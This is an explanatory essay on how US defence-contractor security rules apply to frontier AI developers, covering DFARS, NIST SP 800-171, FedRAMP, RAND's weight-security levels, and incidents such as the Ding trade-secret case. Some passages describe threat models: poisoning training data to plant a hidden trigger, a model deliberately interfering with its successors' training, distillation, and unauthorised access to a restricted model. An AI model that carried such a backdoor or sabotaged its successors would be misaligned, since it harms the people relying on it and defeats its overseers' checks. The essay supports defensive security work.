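# Applying defence-contractor security standards to AI companies that work on national security

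## How defence security rules work and why AI companies now come under them

Defence-contractor security standards are the duties a company takes on when it works for a country's armed forces or intelligence agencies. They govern how the company guards its computers and buildings, who may own it, and what each employee may see. In the United States most of these duties come with a contract, and a company that sells nothing to the government is largely free of them. Shipbuilders and aircraft makers have followed such rules for decades. Since 2025 several of the companies that train the most capable AI models have signed agreements with the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and xAI, which makes Grok.

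### How a rule reaches a contractor

The government buys under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a set of procurement rules that includes standard contract clauses. The Pentagon adds its own clauses through a supplement, the DFARS. A contracting officer, the official authorised to sign for the government, puts the relevant clauses into the invitation to bid and then into the contract. Once the company signs, it must comply with those clauses.

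For unclassified military work, the clause that matters most is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies to any unclassified computer system, run by the contractor or on its behalf, that processes, stores or transmits "covered defense information", a category explained below. If an engineer copies a protected file to a laptop, the laptop becomes a covered system. Systems that never handle such files are not covered, so many contractors build an enclave, a separate part of their systems that meets the strict rules so that the rest of the company does not have to.

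The contractor must meet a federal list of security requirements, NIST SP 800-171, on the covered systems. If it discovers a cyber incident on them, it must work out which machines, accounts and data the intruder reached, and report to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon wants to examine them.

Contractors must also pass the clause down the supply chain, which they call "flow-down". They must copy it into every subcontract that will involve covered defense information, changing only the names of the parties, and each subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. Suppose an AI developer adapts a model to the Army's maintenance records and hires a small firm to label them. If the records are protected, the whole clause applies to the small firm. After a break-in, the firm would report directly to the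 Pentagon and give the developer only the report's number. A developer whose model is part of another company's military software may also be a subcontractor, and can then have these duties without having signed anything with the Pentagon.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July 2026 text that replaces part of the published rules, now requires contracting officers to insert the clause even when they buy commercial products and services. It exempts only purchases made up solely of off-the-shelf items, meaning goods that the government buys in the same form as everyone else. A standard office program fits that description, but an AI model that its maker has adapted to run inside a military network does not.

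### Three kinds of information

The rules that apply depend on the type of government information a company handles. The least sensitive type is ordinary contract information ("Federal contract information" in the regulations). It covers information not meant for public release that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. This would include an unpublished delivery schedule but excludes the details needed to pay an invoice. Companies that handle this information must follow *52.204-21 Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems* (2021), which lists fifteen safeguards. For example, they must limit access to authorised users and verify their identities, wipe old disks before disposal, escort visitors, and scan for malicious code. Like the DFARS clause, this one applies to subcontractors,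 except those selling off-the-shelf items. A rewrite of the FAR has since renumbered it 52.240-93, but the legal blog MSLaw advises contractors to expect the same fifteen safeguards.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict how people handle it, even though it is not classified. The government may hold it, or a company may create or hold it for the government. CUI can include personal records, as well as engineering drawings, data sets and source code that have a military use and whose circulation the Pentagon limits. A Pentagon rule published in the Federal Register in October 2016 brought every category of CUI within "covered defense information". A Pentagon contractor that holds CUI is therefore subject to the DFARS clause described above and, through it, to the 110 requirements of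 NIST SP 800-171.

When a contractor runs a cloud service on the government's behalf, a separate cloud-computing clause sets the security requirements in place of NIST SP 800-171. This matters a good deal for AI because developers mostly sell access to their models over a network. The Pentagon grades each service by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data it may hold.

Classified information is material that the government has formally judged would damage national security if disclosed. Officials grade it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The DFARS clause covers only unclassified systems, and *FAR Overhaul*, the government's current text of the relevant FAR part, deals with classified information under a separate heading, the National Industrial Security Program. The programme's operating manual (NISPOM) applies to the company and its employees as well as its computer systems.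 The company needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may have access to classified information, and the employees who will handle the material need their own clearances. Officials also look at whether a foreign owner or investor could put the information at risk.

These sets of rules are cumulative. Systems that hold CUI or classified information need more than the fifteen basic safeguards, according to the Federal Register notice that created them, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Basic Safeguarding of Contractor Information Systems* (2016). The Pentagon's cybersecurity provisions likewise do not change the duties for classified work. One company can therefore have fifteen safeguards on the computers that hold its contract paperwork, 110 requirements on an enclave for CUI and a government-approved room for classified work, while its research computers come under none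 of these rules.

### What an AI developer makes

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. For practical purposes, the weights are the model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or permission. A thief can also cheaply train the copy further to remove the restraints the developer built in.

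When a weapon is built to order, the Pentagon writes the specification, pays for much of the development, and is often the only customer, perhaps alongside a few allied governments. Much of the sensitive technical data exists because of the contract, so the security rules can cover it from the first drawings. The design then changes slowly over years. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, trains its model at its own expense before any ministry has ordered it, sells it to the public, and releases a better one a few months later. If approving one version took a year, the developer would have released several newer versions by the time the approval was complete.

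Even so, defence officials have begun to call some of these commercial products weapons. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, voiced concern about "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported Michael's view that the companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about what they build, an appeal to responsibility that imposes no duty on anyone.

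The central problem is that the existing rules protect the government's information, while the asset most worth stealing, the weights of a commercial model, belongs to the company. The weights are not CUI, because the government did not provide them, and the company did not generate them for the government under a contract and does not ordinarily hold them on its behalf. No official has classified them either. A version that the company trains on military data under a contract may well be CUI or classified, and the files that soldiers feed into a model remain government information throughout. But a foreign intelligence service that wants the model can target the original weights on the company's own machines, outside the enclave. A contractor could therefore comply fully with its defence clauses and still lose the most valuable thing it owns.

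### From pilot projects to classified networks

The companies moved into defence work quickly. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to help build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for various military tasks. The office called its policy "commercial-first", meaning that it would adapt what the companies already sold rather than commission its own models.

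The headline sum was a maximum. OpenAI had received its award a month before the joint announcement, and the Pentagon initially committed only $1.9 million, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. OpenAI called the work a pilot and gave mostly administrative examples: improving access to health care for service members and their families, making procurement data easier to analyse, and providing some support for cyber defence.

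That award was an "other transaction agreement", which the news site ActuIA described as a way for the Pentagon to fund technology projects without the administrative burdens of a traditional contract. Such agreements are not governed by the FAR, so the standard security clauses do not apply automatically, and the two sides negotiate which protections to include. Knowing that a company has a Pentagon contract is therefore not enough to tell which of the rules above it has accepted.

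Ten months after the joint announcement, the work had become far more sensitive. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Senator Warren's office (2026) noted in a letter to the Pentagon that SpaceX was on the list as an AI developer because it now includes xAI. Oracle joined some hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that Anthropic was missing because of a dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on the military use of its Claude models, which the other companies' systems were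 to replace on the classified networks.

The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for data classified up to Secret, and at Level 7 above it. Work on these networks falls under the rules for classified information, which the early administrative pilots could largely avoid. The Pentagon called all eight firms frontier AI companies, but they do different jobs. OpenAI is known for its models, NVIDIA for the chips that run them, and Oracle for databases and rented computing power. A developer's model weights may well be stored in a data centre that another contractor owns, so the model's security can depend on the terms that contractor has signed.

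Use of the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had also spread. According to the same announcement, more than 1.3 million people had used it in five months, entering tens of millions of prompts.

### Who proposed contractor standards for AI developers

The idea of holding AI developers to defence-contractor standards has no obvious single author, and its early versions did not mention defence contractors. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on good practice for AI laboratories, and one of the measures they asked about was "military-grade information security". The phrase indicated a level of protection but not who would require it.

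In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic recommended two security practices in *Frontier Model Security* and suggested that both could become "procurement requirements applying to AI companies and cloud providers contracting with governments". The first is two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to critical systems and each must ask a colleague for time-limited access, giving a reason. The second is to extend existing federal standards for secure software development to the making of models, so that a model in use has a chain of custody back to the company that built it.

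Anthropic argued for procurement on practical grounds. A 2021 executive order had tied federal software purchases to secure development practices, and software companies invested heavily to keep their federal contracts. Many AI developers also rent computing power from the big US cloud providers, so conditions placed on those providers would spread through much of the industry before any regulator acted. Anthropic wanted two-party control on every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. That is much broader than the DFARS clause, which covers only systems that handle the government's information.

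Two years later, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, made the military comparison explicit, writing that the most dangerous models need "something closer to military-grade governance". Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposed data centres that the government audits, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a new classification system that would treat the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. He drew a comparison with nuclear facilities. The duties would depend on what a model can do, whether or not its maker had ever sold anything to the Pentagon. This would close the gap around the weights, but it would require a law, because a contract clause cannot bind companies that have not agreed to it.

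In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes after studying seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under one scheme, Congress would impose standards on every high-risk developer; under the other, agencies would buy only from developers that had passed a security assessment. They expected the purchasing scheme to provide less security because it would cover only companies that choose to sell to the government, and overly strict requirements might deter them. But it would burden the industry less and could rest on procurement policy without a new statute.

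Congress has since taken up the purchasing route. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October on a proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights.

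## What an AI company has to protect, and against whom

The Banks–Gillibrand proposal concerns model weights, which are a sensible place to start, but an intruder could seriously harm a military customer without accessing them.

### What there is to steal or damage

A model's weights are valuable because they store the results of expensive work in one set of files. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) put the reported cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief who removed the safeguards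 could also pass the unrestricted version on to others.

Unpublished training methods are harder to guard than model weights. RAND noted that a model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the full weights. The same is probably true of most training techniques. Their theft may also do longer-lasting harm, because they help a rival train its next several models, while stolen weights provide only one model that soon becomes outdated.

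Tampering is the bigger worry with training data and code. Developers gather much of their data from public websites or buy it from brokers, so they do not control where it comes from. Someone who plants material in those sources, or alters the training software, can change what the model learns.

The last asset is the running service, such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. An attacker can do harm without copying anything, by shutting the service down at the start of a crisis.

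### Why sabotage matters more to a military buyer

The weight files of leading models are terabytes in size, so a company can make theft slow and easy to notice by limiting how much data leaves its systems. Sabotage requires far less data, and that data enters the systems from outside. A few altered lines of code or a batch of doctored documents may be enough to plant a behaviour in a model that appears only under certain conditions.

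An army has more to fear from a tampered AI model than a shop does, because it has an enemy who would pay a great deal to choose when its tools fail. For example, a model might sort incoming intelligence reports well for a year, then start putting warnings at the bottom of the pile whenever a particular place name comes up. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find the fault, because the testers would not know which name to try. Such tampering can be worse for the army than theft by a foreign state, which would at least leave it with a working model.

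The enclave arrangement does little to protect against tampering that happens before a model is installed. A developer trains its commercial model outside the enclave and then installs it on a classified network. The controls around that network keep intruders out, but the Pentagon bought the model, so they let it in along with any tampering that has already happened.

The saboteur may also be the AI system itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers models that might interfere, deliberately or inadvertently, with how their successors are trained. Anthropic expects this could eventually apply to systems inside government. For the most capable models, it also recommends that developers guard against unauthorised changes by any insider, including the chief executive.

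### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most discussion of how well AI companies protect their model weights now uses the scale in RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing employees, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking in with guns. A method qualified if there was evidence that it had been used, if several experts who knew of secret cases backed it, or, for a newer technique, if most of the experts who commented on it backed it.

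The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by resources. For each class and method, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. The researchers relied largely on these scores to assign each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have thought about them.

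| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights held only on servers, outside security reviews, checks on suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
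| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully disconnected network except for models in production use, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND's scale shows roughly where the defence rules fall. NIST SP 800-171, the security requirements that contractors must meet on systems holding CUI, is one item among many at SL3. Only SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for the most restricted Top Secret material. A company that extended its CUI controls to the machines holding its weights would therefore meet only part of SL3, which RAND designed to stop criminals and insiders, not the best foreign intelligence services.

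The upper security levels are the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about details of SL3 and about the fundamentals of anything higher. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

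RAND also offered the levels as guidance rather than a compliance regime, so a contracting officer could not write "SL4" into a contract and expect both sides to know what it meant. Its study covered only the copying of weights and left out tampering and outages. Many of the measures would also hinder a saboteur, but a high level does not show that a model is free of tampering.

### A draft standard for the top level

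In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn the top of the scale into engineering requirements. They published the draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from the frontier developers. Defenders under the draft must plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades.

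The draft has a wider scope than RAND's report, covering research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the material that goes into a model and the answers that come out. It aims to prevent tampering and outages as well as theft. Development would move to a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit on that network in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from extracting the weights even if the other defences failed. Unlike defence contractors' enclaves, which protect the government's files, these would protect the company's own product.

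The draft is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the main federal catalogue of security controls, and bases its building rules on those for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The accompanying *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, which covers data up to Secret. A developer that adopted all of this would treat its commercial model much as a contractor treats classified material.

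Some of the draft SL5 standard may not work. Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably detect content that a sophisticated attacker has planted in training data, so they require companies to quarantine outside data until software and people have checked it. They are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government. Large transfers between weight enclaves would have to go on physical storage devices, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft is not binding, and the task force notes that the people it thanks, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy at Anthropic, do not necessarily endorse it.

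Other researchers have worked on the smaller step from SL3 to SL4. The 2025 paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a scheme meant to increase the time an intruder needs to extract weights undetected, from minutes or hours to days or years.

### Where the developers stand

Outsiders cannot check which level a given company has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, and the speaker said nobody had stated it publicly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

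Anthropic uses a standard called ASL-3, which aims to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, quotes the list of attackers in scope, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list does not cover a state that designs a new attack specifically for Anthropic. The company narrowed the scope further in May 2025, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), a running log of changes. It had previously excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state, but it now excluded all insiders who were either. That exclusion covers employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who would be among a defence security officer's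 first concerns.

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to invent new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. It had earlier promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, attributes the change to Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer. A summary of the company's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists RAND's "currently not possible" assessment among the company's reasons.

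That argument partly supports government rules. If the obstacle is that a careful company loses ground to careless ones, a rule covering every firm that seeks Pentagon work would reduce the disadvantage, though not against companies that do no such work.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment, gave Anthropic 10% on whether each risk threshold came with a measurable standard for containing the model, and called its estimate of the resources needed "vague". In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group in April 2026, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought them tolerable for that model but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that by August the company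 had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

### What people have actually taken

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND had earlier counted one case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The later report presumably did not class these leaks as theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is only modestly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

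The best-documented loss is of training technology. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began copying confidential files in May 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. By April 2023 he had uploaded more than two thousand pages to his personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He founded his own AI company in China that year and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. They described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*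 (2026), and included chip blueprints.

Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, and upheld the rest. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

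The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding's defence but reflects poorly on Google's security, since a disorganised employee kept uploading files for almost a year. Defence-contractor rules might not have stopped him. The files belonged to Google, and an engineer with ordinary access can copy documents at any company that does not monitor copying.

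Other incidents have come through suppliers and carelessness. Intruders got into Microsoft's email systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic was developing a model called Mythos; *Fortune* reported it and the company confirmed that the model existed, according to the security consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026). A group of outsiders later gained access to Mythos. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that they guessed where the model was online. They used details exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, and access that one of them had through contract work. They were able to use the model but did not take its weights.

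### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, it sends many questions through ordinary accounts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model imitates the original but is not identical to it. Because the weights never leave the developer's servers, rules about who may access them do not prevent this. A list of authorised staff, such as the Senate proposal requires, would not include the people doing the copying.

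RAND counted distillation among its 38 attack methods, though its experts were very unsure how well such AI-specific attacks work. Companies can defend against it with commercial measures, such as limiting how much each account can ask and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a general-use model that does not respond to prompts about distillation. All of these measures make the service somewhat worse for honest customers, and a company that sells to the public cannot stop answering altogether.

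### How much stolen weights are worth

Sceptics can fairly ask why anyone would mount a billion-dollar operation to steal a model that will soon be out of date. Several companies publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and RAND accepts that there is no point in guarding particular copies of a public model. If competitors can match a closed model within months, or faster with distillation, a thief gains only that much time. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model on a useful scale. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which seems too high an estimate if rivals are only months behind.

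The objection is strong for models already on general sale, and it counts against putting all of a company's older models under military-style protection. It is weaker for the newest models. A few months' lead can matter a great deal if a model finds flaws in other people's software, because an attacker could use those flaws before anyone repairs them. A thief may also get a model that answers requests the public version refuses. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model, apart from the limits Anthropic put on what Fable will answer.

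Some of the most valuable models may never go on sale. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of frontier models' value to come from automating research inside AI companies and less from serving customers. In an early sign of this, Axios reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used a system called "Model 2", which the company did not intend to release. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, so theft may be their only quick way to catch up.

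The sceptical argument also does not address sabotage. A model that competitors have overtaken still needs protection from tampering for as long as the military uses it.

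## Cybersecurity rules for unclassified work, and where they stop

DFARS clause 252.204-7012 covers most military work that an AI developer does outside classified networks. The Pentagon wrote the clause to stop contractors from losing its files. Whether it also helps protect a model from theft or sabotage depends almost entirely on which machines handle those files.

### What the clause requires

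The general standard is "adequate security", which *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* defines as protection in proportion to how likely information is to be lost, leaked or altered and how much harm that would do. NIST SP 800-171 is the minimum, and the contractor must add any measures it reasonably judges it may need. The contractor can also ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to excuse it from a requirement that does not apply to its systems, or to accept an equally effective substitute. AI developers may need such an exception, since many of them rent computing power. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports complaints from American universities that some requirements assume an organisation manages its own equipment on its own premises, and that organisations relying on cloud services cannot realistically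 meet them.

A "cyber incident" is any action taken through a computer network that compromises a system or its information, or that might harm either, even if the intruder takes nothing. The company must report an incident within 72 hours, send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, and give military investigators access to its equipment if they ask. Under the Department of War's July 2026 rules, contracting officers must not treat a report by itself as proof of poor security, which removes one reason for companies not to report.

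If an affected system was running a model, the copy that an AI developer must preserve as evidence may include the model's weights, and the Pentagon can request that copy. The government must protect any trade secrets it receives this way, but the company now has an extra copy of its most valuable files to guard, just after a break-in.

Under this clause, a company generally does not have to tell the Pentagon if an intruder copies a model's weights from a cluster that holds no covered defense information and gets no further. The company must report the break-in, however, if it hampers services that the contract designates as critical to military transport or logistics.

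A contractor that stores covered files with an outside cloud provider must make sure the provider meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the civilian government's approval scheme for cloud services, and follows the same rules on incidents and evidence. An engineer who uploads a protected Army spreadsheet to an ordinary file-sharing service has therefore probably put the company in breach, even if the company's own machines are secure.

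### The 110 requirements inside an AI company

The clause refers to the version of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) SP 800-171 in force when the Pentagon invites bids. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but a Pentagon order holds contractors to Revision 2, according to *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a notice from ND-ISAC, the defence industry's group for sharing cyber-threat information. The Department of War confirmed Revision 2 as the baseline in July 2026, when it suspended part of CMMC, its programme for checking compliance.

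Revision 2 sorts its 110 requirements into 14 families. The University of Hawaii's *CMMC Level 2 Scoping*, a guide for its researchers, sets out each one. Access control is the largest, with 22 requirements. Another 16 protect networks and communications, and 11 concern how users and devices prove their identity. The remaining families cover training, audit logs, software settings, incident response, maintenance, storage media, staff screening, building security, risk assessment, reviews of the company's own security, and the detection of flaws and malicious code.

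The developer in the earlier example, which adapts a model to the Army's maintenance records, must give each person only the access their job requires, so a researcher on another project cannot open the records. It must also be able to trace every action on the system to an individual user, which is harder when engineers hand work to AI agents. The requirements cover "processes acting on behalf of authorized users" as well as the users themselves. If ten agents share one account, the logs may not show which engineer started which agent.

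The software rules would also slow researchers down. The company must either block unauthorised programs or allow only those it has approved, and must control what users install. AI researchers constantly install open-source packages, often written by strangers, and inside the enclave they would have to wait for approval of each new one. The approval step matters because a tampered package is an easy way for an attacker to get into a training system.

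The company must also encrypt CUI with products that have passed federal testing. Training spreads data across many chips that exchange it constantly, and encrypting all that traffic could slow the work. The rules allow physical safeguards instead of encryption for data in transit, so a locked and monitored machine room may be enough for traffic that never leaves it. The company must wipe any disks that held CUI before it reuses them. The adapted model is harder to deal with because models can memorise passages from their training data, so the company would be wise to treat the new weights as a file that contains CUI.

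These measures would help protect a model if the company applied them to one, but they mainly address secrecy. Ross and Pillitteri (2024) explain in the introduction to the third revision of *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* that protecting CUI is primarily about confidentiality, although many of the same mechanisms also prevent unauthorised changes. The third revision adds a family of requirements on supply-chain risk, where checks on bought-in training data would fit most naturally. By staying with Revision 2, the Pentagon has left out the part most relevant to poisoned data.

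### Stricter requirements for state attackers

NIST SP 800-172 supplements SP 800-171 with extra protections for CUI that foreign states are especially likely to want because it belongs to a critical programme or a "high value asset". NIST released the current revision on 13 May 2026. The supplement assumes that the contractor already meets SP 800-171 and that a capable attacker will sometimes get in anyway, so much of it deals with limiting the damage and continuing to operate during an attack.

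The final draft of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) goes much further. A company might need two people to authorise a sensitive operation, much as Anthropic proposed for frontier models in 2023. It might also have to run decoy systems to lure intruders, search its networks for attackers who have evaded detection, and hire testers to break in. Other requirements cover the citizenship of staff and ways to verify that nobody has altered a device. The revision also extends the aims beyond secrecy to integrity and availability, which matter more to an army worried about sabotage.

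These requirements apply only if an agency decides that the information is sensitive enough, chooses the requirements it wants and writes them into the contract. The law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) counts 80 new requirements in the revision, but the highest level of CMMC still uses 24 from the 2021 version, and the Pentagon would need a new regulation to change that. Many requirements also contain blanks for details such as a tool or a time period. If the agency does not fill them in, the contractor does, and it has an incentive to choose something easy.

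### FedRAMP and the Impact Levels

When soldiers use a model over a network, the developer or its cloud partner is running a service for the government, and the rules for cloud services replace SP 800-171. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a provider documents its security against a Low, Moderate or High baseline, assessors test it, and other agencies can reuse the results instead of examining the same product again. The baselines come from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which NIST also derived SP 800-171.

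The Pentagon adds its own requirements and grades the result by Impact Level. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, Level 4 for CUI, Level 5 for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 for data up to Secret. (The Pentagon dropped Levels 1 and 3.) *SL5 Control Catalog* describes Level 6 as FedRAMP High plus three sets of controls, including one for classified information, with a rule for which set prevails if two conflict.

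To get its model onto an approved service, a developer can either take its own service through the approval process or install the model in a region that a large cloud provider has already had approved. The second is usually quicker, because the provider has already dealt with the buildings, the hardware and much of the network. The two companies then divide the remaining duties, such as managing accounts and reviewing logs. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, grants the cloud service provisional approval, and the military office that wants to use it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

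The approval covers the cloud service, and the assessors check areas such as access, encryption and software updates. They do not inspect how the developer trained the model or who could have altered it before deployment. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, the approving office may review the change, but it has no standard way to examine the model itself, which is the most important component of the service.

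### One developer, system by system

Suppose a developer serves its model to an Army logistics office from a cloud region approved at Level 4. Staff there type in CUI and upload documents. A few of the developer's engineers test the model on Army files in an enclave. Meanwhile, the developer trains its next model on its ordinary cluster, using public and licensed data.

| System | What it holds | In scope? |
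|---|---|---|
| Cloud region that serves the model | Army prompts, documents and answers; a copy of the weights | Yes, under the cloud rules and Impact Level 4 |
| Enclave for testing | Army files | Yes, under all of SP 800-171 |
| Login and security-monitoring tools that guard the enclave | Accounts and logs | Partly: only the requirements relevant to the protection they provide |
| Tools for customer support and for spotting misuse | Army prompts, if the company copies them out of the region | Only if it does |
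| Release system that sends finished models to the region | Weights and software | Normally no |
| Training cluster | Training data; the current and next models' weights | No |
| Research code and staff chat | Training methods | No |

The same weights are therefore stored in the cloud region under the government's standard and on the training cluster under whatever standard the company has chosen, so a thief would target the cluster.

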